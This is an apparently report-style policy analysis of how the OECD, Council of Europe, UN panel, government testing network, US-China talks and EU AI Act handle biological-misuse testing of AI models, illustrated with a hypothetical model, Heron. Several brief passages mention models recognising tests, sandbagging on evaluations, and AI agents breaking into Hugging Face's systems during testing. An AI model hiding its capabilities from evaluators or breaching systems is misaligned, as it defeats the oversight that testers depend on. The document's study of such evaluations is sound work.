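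Suppose Heron's developer writes in its report that it tests for CBRN risks with outside specialists before every major release, and a competitor writes the same. Even if both statements are true and informative, a reader can't tell whether either company compared its model with novices or with experts, whether the model had search tools, or what score would have stopped the release. The OECD's questionnaire covers a company's practices as a whole, whereas the STREAM reporting format covers these details for a single evaluation of a single model.

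Filing a report does not mean that a company has passed a test. CADE notes that the OECD lists participants under a Hiroshima Process brand but does not endorse or certify them. Companies file mainly to benefit their reputations, and a company with poor biological tests can choose not to file.

The OECD has since revised the framework. Version 2.0 is open to organisations that deploy or supply advanced AI as well as those that develop it, and they can file reports at any time. The next review will include reports received by 1 September 2026. The OECD's deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, told IT-Online that the streamlined process would particularly help small and medium-sized firms.

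Expanding the reporting system to small organisations might reach some makers of specialised biological models, a group the Seoul commitments mostly left out. But a shorter form that suits everyone has less space for detailed technical questions. To make up for this, the OECD could add an optional set of questions, modelled on STREAM, for organisations that run biological evaluations. The reporting system already has a website, a regular review and the participation of several leading developers, so this would probably be the easiest way to turn one of the three processes into a common reporting format. Each company would still choose its own tests and threshold for action.

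### What the Council of Europe convention requires

The Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. Lawyers generally describe it as the first binding international treaty on AI. It binds states, which must change their own laws or practices where necessary.

Article 16 of the Council of Europe convention, the provision closest to a testing duty, requires each state to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures should reflect the severity and likelihood of harm, according to Newsbeast's Greek news report *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*. Where appropriate, they must include testing a system before its first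 use and again after a significant change.

The convention does not mention biological weapons, and its text can be read as covering them or not. There is a decent argument that it does, because a biological attack could kill large numbers of people and the right to life is a human right. Measures should become stricter as potential harm becomes more severe, so mass death ought to justify careful testing even if it is unlikely. However, the drafters were mostly concerned with how AI affects people's rights when someone uses it on or around them, for instance in public services or elections. A government could set up a respectable system for assessing those effects, never consider weapons, and plausibly claim to have met Article 16.

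The convention's treatment of private companies is a bigger obstacle, because they build nearly all the leading models. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a state must address the risks either by applying the convention's principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose. States announce their choice in a formal declaration.

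The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three of these declarations. Norway declared that it will apply Chapters II to VI, which include the duty to manage risk, to private companies. The EU will use its AI Act to apply the same chapters to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the Union. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures without specifying them.

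If the treaty bound Norway, the EU and Ukraine, Heron's developer could face three different sets of rules. Norway would have to apply the convention's risk-management duty to the company in some form. In the EU, the developer would follow the AI Act and probably notice no difference, although the Union would have taken on an international duty to keep adequate rules in place. In Ukraine, the developer would have to wait to learn what was required of it. None of the three declarations specifies how to test a model.

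States may also exempt activities related to protecting their national security, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes most research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights.

These exemptions are common in human rights treaties, but they matter more for biological testing than for most uses of AI. A government institute is a public authority, so the convention would normally apply to its work in full. But if the institute tests models for weapons risks, its government can easily describe the work as national security and keep the method and results out of any common system. A state would find it harder to use the exemption for Heron's developer, which is testing a commercial product meant for ordinary customers.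 The treaty could therefore influence companies' tests more than governments' own, if states chose to apply it to companies.

### Why the convention is not yet in force

In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the convention, including the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Fifteen are Council of Europe member states. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 at a meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

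To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it isn't a member state. The treaty then takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed, according to the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, which is a copy of an encyclopedia article. Even if four more governments had ratified the convention before the end of October, it could not have entered into force until 1 February 2027, so it was not binding on anyone in December 2026.

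*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, discusses the delay, drawing on work by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh. Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but so far serves mainly to signal support. A government gains some credit by signing. Ratifying adds little more and may require a vote in parliament, a legal review and new domestic rules. Signatories must refrain from defeating the treaty's purpose, but this falls well short of a duty to test anything.

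The United States signed the Council of Europe convention in September 2024, but it has since rejected global governance of AI at the New Delhi summit and now seems unlikely to ratify the convention. Without ratification, the convention could affect American developers only through the rules of other countries where they do business.

Once the treaty is in force, the states that have ratified it will meet as a Conference of the Parties. The Conference would interpret the text, follow how states carry it out and gradually develop shared expectations. Portfolio describes it as neither a court nor an authority that can impose penalties. The convention also allows the Conference to make specific recommendations on interpretation and application, so it could adopt technical guidance. For example, it could recommend that states treat help with biological weapons as a severe risk under Article 16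 and expect developers to follow a test method written by specialists elsewhere.

The Council of Europe has already produced guidance of this general kind. In November 2024 its committee on AI adopted HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A recommendation on biological testing would also be non-binding, and the conference would need outside help to write one because its expertise is in law and human rights. The recommendation might be most useful for settling whether Article 16 covers biological misuse. If Article 16 does, governments that had ratified the convention would find it harder to argue that risk management without any biological testing was good enough. Making a particular test compulsory would take an amendment or a separate protocol, which each state would have to accept.

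### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The G7 and the Council of Europe leave out much of the world, including China. According to the UN's trade and development agency, 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly tried to address this by creating two bodies that serve all its members, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

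The panel has 40 members from every region, including scientists from the United States, China, Russia, India and Iran. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also led the scientific report that came out of Bletchley, and the journalist Maria Ressa. Members serve three-year terms (NDTV, *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI*) and act independently of governments and companies. Their task is to assess the evidence on AI and record where scientists agree and disagree. The panel's mandate requires its work to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

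The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first findings in a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The panel included biotechnology among the fields in which advanced AI might let novices do serious harm. It wrote that studies show AI is gradually reducing the expertise needed to develop and deploy engineered biological agents, but that the extent of the risk is still an open question. It also said it could not yet draw confident conclusions about the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies by non-state actors.

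The panel's uncertainty is a fair reading of the evidence, since novices' large gains on computer-based tasks did not show up in the laboratory trial. But it also limits what governments can do with the panel's report. A regulator could not cite the report to support a numerical threshold for biological uplift, and a company could quote its caution to play down the danger.

The panel was much more definite about the state of testing. Companies design most of the safety evaluations of their own models, and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. Developers' thresholds for restricting a model operate "without standardized evaluation or external verification", and there are "no comparable evaluation standards" across jurisdictions. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, so a low score on a dangerous-capability test may reflect how the model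 behaved during the test rather than what it can do.

The panel wrote that testers should evaluate the whole deployed system, including the tools, the environment and the users, and not just the model. This would settle the disagreement over Heron's tool access, because testers should switch on the literature search tool if customers will have it. But a deployed system also includes its safeguards, which capability tests usually leave out. A biological standard based on the panel's principle would need to require tests both with and without safeguards, or a developer could report a well-trained refusal as a lack of dangerous knowledge.

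Some passages of the panel's report come close to recommending a policy. The panel argued that rapid international action on shared standards could help prevent companies and countries from sacrificing safety to compete, and that bodies such as the UN have a critical role in coordinating global standards. *AI explained*, from the UN's information centre for western Europe (UNRIC), summarises the report as finding that stronger independent evaluation and common standards "are needed". However, the panel did not propose a test, a threshold or an organisation to enforce either.

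Governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue, a forum for discussing cooperation and sharing experience. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published less than a week earlier, was meant to give them a common scientific starting point. It covered biological misuse both as a possible danger and as a gap in the evidence. The second Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027, when the panel's next annual report should be ready.

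Neither the UN scientific panel nor the Dialogue sets rules, because the General Assembly did not give them that power. It could have given them little, since its own resolutions on such matters are recommendations to member states. The panel's experts cannot commit their home countries. Governments attend the Dialogue, but discussing a testing method there does not oblige them to use it. Withholding rule-making power was probably also necessary to include everyone, since many governments will accept scientific assessments from a body without being willing to take orders from it.

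Keeping the science separate from the law has an advantage. If the panel's definition of a "novice" automatically became law in dozens of countries, governments would have a strong reason to fight over who sat on the panel and what it wrote. Scientists from rival powers might find it easier to agree on a definition without legal consequences, and others might find it easier to copy. The G7 could put it in an annex to the Hiroshima code, and the OECD could use it in a questionnaire.

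The panel can also work quickly. In September 2026 it published its first thematic brief, a short assessment of a single issue, about two months after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the brief, which dealt with the loss of human control over AI. A brief on biological evaluations could use the same format. It could set out which tests give useful evidence, which terms scientists already use in the same way, and what research would close the gap that the panel identified in July. Governments would then have an agreed scientific basis for a standard, but they would still need another body to write it and a reason for developers to follow it.

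## Joint testing by government institutes, and the US-China talks

Several governments now employ people to test AI models, and these testers are better placed than diplomats to write a test method. Since November 2024 they have worked together in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, but it discusses AI risks with the United States in a separate dialogue that the two countries' presidents confirmed in September 2026.

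### The Network's change of name

The Network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and grew out of the statement of intent that national leaders annexed to their Seoul declaration. Its members dropped that name after meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain also became coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members wanted to concentrate on the science of measuring and evaluating AI. The British minister for AI presented this mainly as a way to build public trust so that countries can benefit from the technology. The coordinator helps shape the work, but the announcement gives it no authority over the other institutes.

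The new purpose could help, because a biological standard needs good measurement. But a group devoted to measurement has a less obvious reason to study dangerous capabilities than a group of safety institutes does, and it could choose much easier subjects.

The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the US government's standards agency. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI with founding the Network and says its aims in taking part include promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence". Given that last aim, China is unlikely to be invited or to want to join. Chinese developers would therefore use the Network's test methods only if they or their government chose to copy them.

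### Three joint exercises, none on biology

The Network's members have run three joint testing exercises. The first was a pilot for larger exercises, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an openly published model from Meta, on its academic knowledge, its tendency to make up answers and its ability in several languages. They presented the exercise at the founding meeting in November 2024.

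The second exercise tested whether models that seem safe in English are safe in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The institutes tried more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, on two openly published models. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the difference depended on the type of harm. Automated grading also varied in reliability when the institutes compared it with human judgement.

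In the third exercise, from July 2025, the institutes tested AI agents on fraud, cybersecurity and leaking sensitive information. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) explains that the main aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models. Testers who check only an agent's final answer can miss risks in the steps that led to it.

None of the three exercises covered biology, but some of their lessons would carry over. If Heron's developer tests its refusals only in English, for example, a good result is weak evidence of how the model responds to the same biological request in Farsi. An automated grader that works well on English answers may also misjudge answers in Kiswahili. But the exercises did not show whether the same institutes could share dangerous biological material, because fraud and privacy prompts are fairly safe to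 pass between governments.

The Australian government's lists of participants for the second and third exercises do not include the United States. Most of the leading developers are American, and they will probably give less weight to a method that CAISI has not tested with the other institutes.

### What the 2026 best-practice document asks of a tester

In February 2026 the Network published a short list of points its members agreed on. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agreed, among other things, that testers should state their objective before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report how uncertain their results are. Participants in the talks saw value in report templates but could not agree on how flexible these should be. They also left open how much information testers should share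 when it might help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science turned some of this into its first full guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which it completed in July 2026 around a meeting in Seoul. The document builds on a draft guide from NIST and is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. It covers tests that use existing question sets and grade the answers automatically, often with another language model.

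An outside organisation that wanted to follow the Network's guidance while testing Heron on virology questions would first have to decide why it was testing and define exactly what it wanted to measure. "Answering practical questions about virology experiments" would be a usable definition, but "danger" would not. The tester should also list what the definition leaves out and justify any claim that the results apply to the real world. These steps make it harder to go from a quiz score to a claim about whether novices could make a weapon.

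The tester then surveys the available benchmarks and reads their questions where possible. It should reject any benchmark so easy that strong models all score about the same, and consider whether the questions might have been in Heron's training data. If it plans to compare Heron with people, the human scores should come from a large enough group to be statistically sound.

The next step is the test protocol, the full set of procedures for running the test. The tester should grade every model's answers in the same way, but it may word the questions differently for different models if the goal is to find the most each can do, since a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. The Network calls this search for a model's real ability "capability elicitation". To avoid inflating the score, the tester divides the questions into separate groups. It tries out ideas on two to five questions,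 adjusts its prompts and settings on 70–80% of the set, and uses the remaining 20–30% only once, for the final score. It also records every setting, including whether Heron's safeguards were on and why.

The organisation should start the test with small trial runs and log every question, answer and setting. It should read some transcripts to look for refusals, formatting errors, cheating, such as looking up answers online, and signs that Heron had recognised the test. It should also check any automated grader against human judgement on a sample of answers.

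Almost all of this advice would work for a benchmark of biology questions, although the Network's document never mentions biology and its example of a misuse risk comes from cybersecurity. The instruction to record safeguards is especially useful in biology, where a low score may only mean that the model refused to answer.

Dividing the questions between adjusting prompts and final scoring causes more trouble. Good biological questions take experts a long time to write, so the sets can be small. If a set has 100 questions and the tester saves 30 for the final score, Heron's 46% with a search tool would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, and the tester could not be confident that Heron was better than the experts, who scored 35%. With all 100 questions, the margin would be about 10 points, and the low end of Heron's range would be just above the experts' 35%.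 The Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb, so a tester could reasonably adjust its prompts on harmless biology questions and save the whole sensitive set for the final score.

The Network wants testers to keep full records so that others can check their work, but a complete log of a successful biological test might contain dangerous instructions. The document recommends keeping benchmark questions private to keep them out of training data, but does not explain how to store or share hazardous answers.

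The document excludes many of the methods that matter most in biology, including red-teaming, tests of safeguards, assessments that need subject experts, and studies of human uplift. It also excludes agent tasks, though the Network thinks that much of the advice applies to them. The document doesn't explain how to build a benchmark or interpret a result. It also leaves open what a tester with little money should do first, and whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice.

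Institutes A and B could therefore both follow the guidance on Heron and still disagree in all the ways they did before. Each may choose the baseline that suits its purpose and need only record its decision about the search tool, and the Network offers no advice on interpreting scores. Following the guidance would let each institute use the other's records to find the reason for the disagreement, which is useful but would not give them a common verdict.

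The guidance is voluntary, and nobody checks whether testers follow it. Members plan further documents, mostly about AI agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Agent tasks are one of the main kinds of biological test, so these documents could be more useful for biology than the first, even if their examples again come from other fields.

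### What Britain and the United States have tested together

Britain and the United States have worked together on biological testing more closely than the Network as a whole has. They signed an agreement on AI testing in April 2024, and later that year their institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Both rounds of testing covered biological capabilities, cyberattacks and software development. The institutes published joint reports in November and December 2024, and warned that the findings were preliminary because the testers had limited time and resources.

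These tests were joint in a fairly loose sense, since the institutes ran separate, complementary tests and then combined their findings. This is a sensible way to learn a lot about a model in a few weeks, but it reveals little about whether two institutes using the same method would reach the same result, which a common standard would need to establish.

The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became CAISI that June. Both still work on national security risks, including biological ones, and Britain also has a national AI Biosecurity Lab. CAISI's instructions also put more weight on standards. NIST reports that the US commerce secretary told CAISI to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry write voluntary standards.

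Their more recent joint public work includes a paper on analysing the logs of AI tests, which the Network's guidance cites. The guidance also takes much of its structure from NIST's draft and relies on British work for capability elicitation. So the two countries already have a good deal of influence over how the other eight members test models, without having to share their most sensitive tests.

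### Why sensitive biological tests stay in small groups

To repeat a test exactly, a second institute needs the questions, the model's answers and the graders' notes. If these leaked from a fraud test, they would do little harm. In a biology test, the most informative transcript is one in which the model answered a dangerous question correctly and in detail, so a leak could help someone cause the harm being tested for. Each extra institute exposes this material to more staff and more computers, and brings it under another set of secrecy laws.

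In a paper that UK AISI summarises, the Canadian institute argues that testers should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive details, including CBRN datasets and successful ways round safeguards. Withholding these details also protects the test, because developers may train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and a high score then means much less.

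The need for access to models probably also keeps the groups small. A developer that shares an unreleased model with a government institute risks exposing a valuable commercial secret, and it may accept that risk for one or two institutes but not for ten. Britain and the United States also have long experience sharing intelligence, so they already have vetted staff and rules for handling each other's secrets. Kenya and South Korea, for example, have no comparable arrangement with each other.

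However, outsiders can't repeat a secret test, so they have to trust the people who ran it. If Institutes A and B privately conclude that Heron is safe, a third government can't tell whether they compared it with novices or experts, or whether they disagreed. The Network could reduce this problem without circulating anything dangerous. All ten members could use the same method on harmless biology questions and check whether their results matched. A smaller group could then apply that method to the sensitive questions and publish a summary in one of the reporting formats drawn up by experts. The other governments would still have to decide whether to accept the result without repeating the test, which is known as mutual recognition.

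### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China would find it much harder to share sensitive biological tests, since each regards the other as a military rival. Their official talks on AI are also recent and have been interrupted. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the first meeting took place in Geneva in May 2024, but the channel did not survive the change of American government. Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) reports that President Trump agreed with Xi to start a new dialogue when he visited Beijing in May 2026.

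US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng worked out the arrangements in a twelve-hour session in New York on 20 September. They lead the dialogue as part of regular US-China trade talks and have held its first session, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The ministry did not mention a role for CAISI or a Chinese testing body. Trade negotiators can reach a deal quickly and have direct access to their presidents, but they would need outside specialists to discuss the details of a biological test.

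Both governments published the outcome after Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. The AI agreement is the seventh item in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Under the agreement, the two sides would hold a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, meet next in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

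The American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but otherwise describes the same arrangement. Neither the Chinese passage on AI nor the American wording that Berkowitz quotes mentions biology, weapons or the testing of models.

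### Whether the talks include biology

The clearest link to biology, though an uncertain one, comes from an interview Bessent gave on 21 September. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*, which carries a report by the Turkish agency Anadolu, says he described the next step as defining shared protocols for critical threats, listed as uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors. But the direct quotation in *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* doesn't mention biological weapons. In it, Bessent wants the two sides to agree on "what the leading AI dangers are", and gives as examples uncontrollable agents, non-state actors and "cyber non-state actors". He may have mentioned biological weapons elsewhere in the interview, or the reporter may have inferred them from "non-state actors".

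Chinese officials have been no more specific. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two presidents had agreed to use the dialogue to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" (Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)). That wording could cover help with a biological weapon, but it could equally mean fraud or fake videos. A foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" and repeated China's view that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The United States rejects global governance of AI, so a two-country dialogue may be the most that both can accept for now.

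Chinese scholars have made a more explicit case for including biology. A text from Tsinghua CISS, the security studies centre where Xiao is deputy director, names biological risk as an area of common interest for the two countries. It argues that AI could lower the technical barriers to misuse, and that neither country gains if small groups acquire abilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. The newsletter aisafetychina reports another proposal from Tsinghua, which dismisses a sweeping agreement as unrealistic and suggests narrower topics, including technical exchanges on safety evaluation and talks about terminology. Those two topics would be a reasonable start on a common standard, because the two sides could agree on what "novice" means without revealing their test questions.

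Bessent came closest to endorsing such exchanges in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is the most relevant statement about the dialogue for a testing standard, because it concerns the period before release, when a developer can still hold a model back. However, he was giving one side's expectation in a prepared speech, and he did not say which risks the tests would cover.

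### The incident channel

The planned communication channel would be used at a later stage, after an AI incident has occurred. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) describes the original American proposal as a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The idea followed a summer in which AI agents had broken into computer systems during tests. A government might easily mistake such an attack for a deliberate one by a foreign power, and a fast warning could prevent that mistake.

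How the channel would apply to biological misuse is less clear. Suppose an American institute finds that Heron gives novices substantial help towards a biological weapon, and that people in China can already download the model. Nobody has yet misused it. China would have good reason to want a warning, but the two governments have not published a definition of an incident that would settle whether the finding counts. A few days before the presidents met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the public statements also do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

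The two governments would need something close to a shared capability threshold to decide which findings deserve a warning, and enough confidence in each other's tests to take an alert seriously. If they had no common definition of "significant uplift", an institute's warning about it might cause panic or be ignored.

### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The main result on AI was military. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This goes beyond the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA, the US government's broadcaster,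 noted that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

In its official account, China announced an "action plan" for the relationship as a whole. The White House had not yet published an account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared shortly after the meeting. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi called on both countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Neither Xi in that remark nor Bessent in his description of the military agreement mentioned biological weapons or exchanging testing methods.

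Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to create some shared safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. These could in principle include testing. But at the Asia-Pacific summit he had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting his government had tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips.

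Under those conditions, a joint biological test or an agreed threshold looks unlikely. Exchanging methods would be much easier, because the Network's guidance is already public and CAISI could discuss it with Chinese testers without revealing sensitive test questions or promising regulation.

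## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable AI models to evaluate them, and it applies in all 27 member states. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026. The Act does not contain a biological test. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet the requirement but leaves most of the method to them.

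### The models the duty covers

The duty to evaluate applies to general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 51* (official text as of July 2026) includes any model with "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A company may contest the presumption by using evidence of the model's capabilities to show that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

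Suppose a hypothetical model, Heron, took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Its developer must evaluate it to offer it in the EU, wherever the company is based. Publishing Heron openly would not remove this requirement, because the Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk.

Computing power indicates a model's general ability reasonably well but its biological danger poorly, and the Act may not cover specialised biological models at all. The best-studied case is ESM3, a model that generates protein designs. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) compared its abilities with the steps that lead to biological harm in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. They concluded that the makers of such models should have to assess and reduce the risks, but found the Act ambiguous about whether they must.

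ESM3 would first have to count as general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines treat the ability to generate language as a sign of this, and an article in Tech Policy Press argues that protein sequences are a language too. That seems a stretch, since the guidelines use "language" to mean text and speech. The article's stronger argument is that the guidelines also allow for unusually versatile models that fail the language test, so a large biological model might qualify.

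Even if the protein model ESM3 counted as a general-purpose model, the Act would not presume that it poses systemic risk, because its largest version took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the threshold. The Commission would have to designate it as a systemic-risk model. The Act also excludes models developed and used only for scientific research, which could exempt some academic tools. For now, the duty to test for biological misuse falls mainly on developers of large language models.

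### How a general duty reaches biology

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk, usually its developer, to evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to draw out harmful behaviour. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and other attacks.

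The standardised protocols that the law refers to don't exist yet for biology. Heron's developer can fairly say that it used the best methods available, so the only real test of its work is whether it meets the "state of the art". Developers run most of the evaluations, so they have much influence over what counts as state of the art.

Article 55 doesn't mention biology, but Recital 110, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act's purpose, does. It lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks among those that need attention, "such as the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered" for developing, acquiring or using weapons. The recital attributes this to "international approaches", and its wording closely follows the voluntary G7 code of conduct, which G7 leaders had welcomed months earlier, while the EU was still negotiating the Act.

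Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't create a duty by itself. The Act's definition of systemic risk supports including biological misuse, because it covers serious effects on public health, safety and security. The European Commission, in its questions and answers on the Act, gives lower barriers to chemical or biological weapons as an example of systemic risk. Heron's developer would struggle to argue that it may ignore biology, but it could still dispute how far a barrier must fall before the risk becomes systemic.

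The duty is compulsory, but a developer can show in any of three ways that it has complied. It can follow the code of practice until a harmonised European standard exists. Once there is a standard, following it gives a presumption of conformity as far as the standard covers the duty. Under *Article 55*, a developer that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

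### Taking Heron through the code

Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. The first is to adopt a safety framework much like those that companies promised in Seoul. Providers must send this framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

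Heron's developer starts by identifying the risks. The code specifies four that every signatory with such a model must examine: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Cohere left biological risk out of its Seoul framework, but as a signatory to the code it could not do so for a model in this class. The CBRN category covers accidents as well as attacks, and models that make the worst outcome more severe as well as those that make an attack easier to carry out.

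The developer then makes its first important choice, which is how to write the scenarios describing how the harm might come about. If a scenario features a novice working alone, the developer will probably compare Heron with novices. A scenario about a trained biologist who lacks one specialised skill will need a different comparison group and harder questions. The code requires the scenarios to be appropriate but doesn't supply a standard set.

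The code lets the developer choose among evaluation methods, including question sets, agent tasks, red-teaming and human uplift studies, but it sets conditions on quality. The tests must be scientifically rigorous, others must be able to reproduce them, and some must be open-ended, to catch unexpected abilities. Testers must try as hard to draw out the model's abilities as a realistic attacker would, and must guard against the model underperforming on purpose.

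That last condition largely settles one of the disagreements between Institutes A and B. Heron scores 30% from memory and 46% with a literature search tool. If attackers could easily give it such a tool, a developer that reported only the 30% would struggle to defend its test under the code. Several of the companies' Seoul frameworks don't mention drawing out a model's full abilities, so the code improves on voluntary practice.

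The developer must also decide in advance what level of risk it will accept. For CBRN, it must define tiers in measurable terms rather than with words like "severe", and base them at least partly on what the model can do. It must include one tier that the model has not reached and leave a safety margin. But the developer sets the tiers, so two companies could set different ones and both follow the code. Heron's developer could put the critical tier at 15 points above human experts, which Heron does not reach at 11 points above, while a competitor could put its own at any score above experts.

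If the developer judges the risk unacceptable, it may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk. It can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train Heron to refuse, monitor what users ask or give access only to vetted people. The developer again chooses which safeguards to combine, but they must withstand attempts to defeat them. Signatories made a similar promise in Seoul to hold back a dangerous model. Under the code, breaking the promise could count as evidence that the company has broken the law.

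An outside evaluator normally has to test Heron as well. The developer must find one with expertise in the subject and good information security. The code waives outside testing if Heron is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process, or if a proper search finds nobody qualified. The second exception could matter in biology, because few organisations have both the scientific knowledge and the security that such tests need.

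The developer must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time Heron goes on sale, explaining why it considers the risk acceptable. The report describes the evaluations and safeguards, attaches or summarises any outside evaluators' reports, and includes a small random sample of the test questions and Heron's answers so that officials can check the company's interpretation of the score. A developer acting in good faith may send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The developer decides the report's layout and much of its detail. The public may see only a summary, and only if publishing it helps assess or reduce the risk.

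The AI Office does not approve models before release, and if a developer submits its report on launch day, the Office has no time to study it first. The system depends on the developer's honest judgement before release and on the Commission's power to act afterwards.

After launch, the developer has to keep watching for problems and report serious incidents. It has two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. These deadlines are clear but suit biology poorly. If a researcher shows that Heron gives novices far more help than the developer thought, the discovery is not a serious incident, because nobody has yet been harmed. The developer would have to reconsider its risk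 assessment and update the Model Report, which is slower and depends more on its own judgement.

### GovAI's three obstacles

In October 2026, GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, examined how these rules apply to biology. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* identifies three obstacles to effective oversight and makes nine recommendations focused on five priorities.

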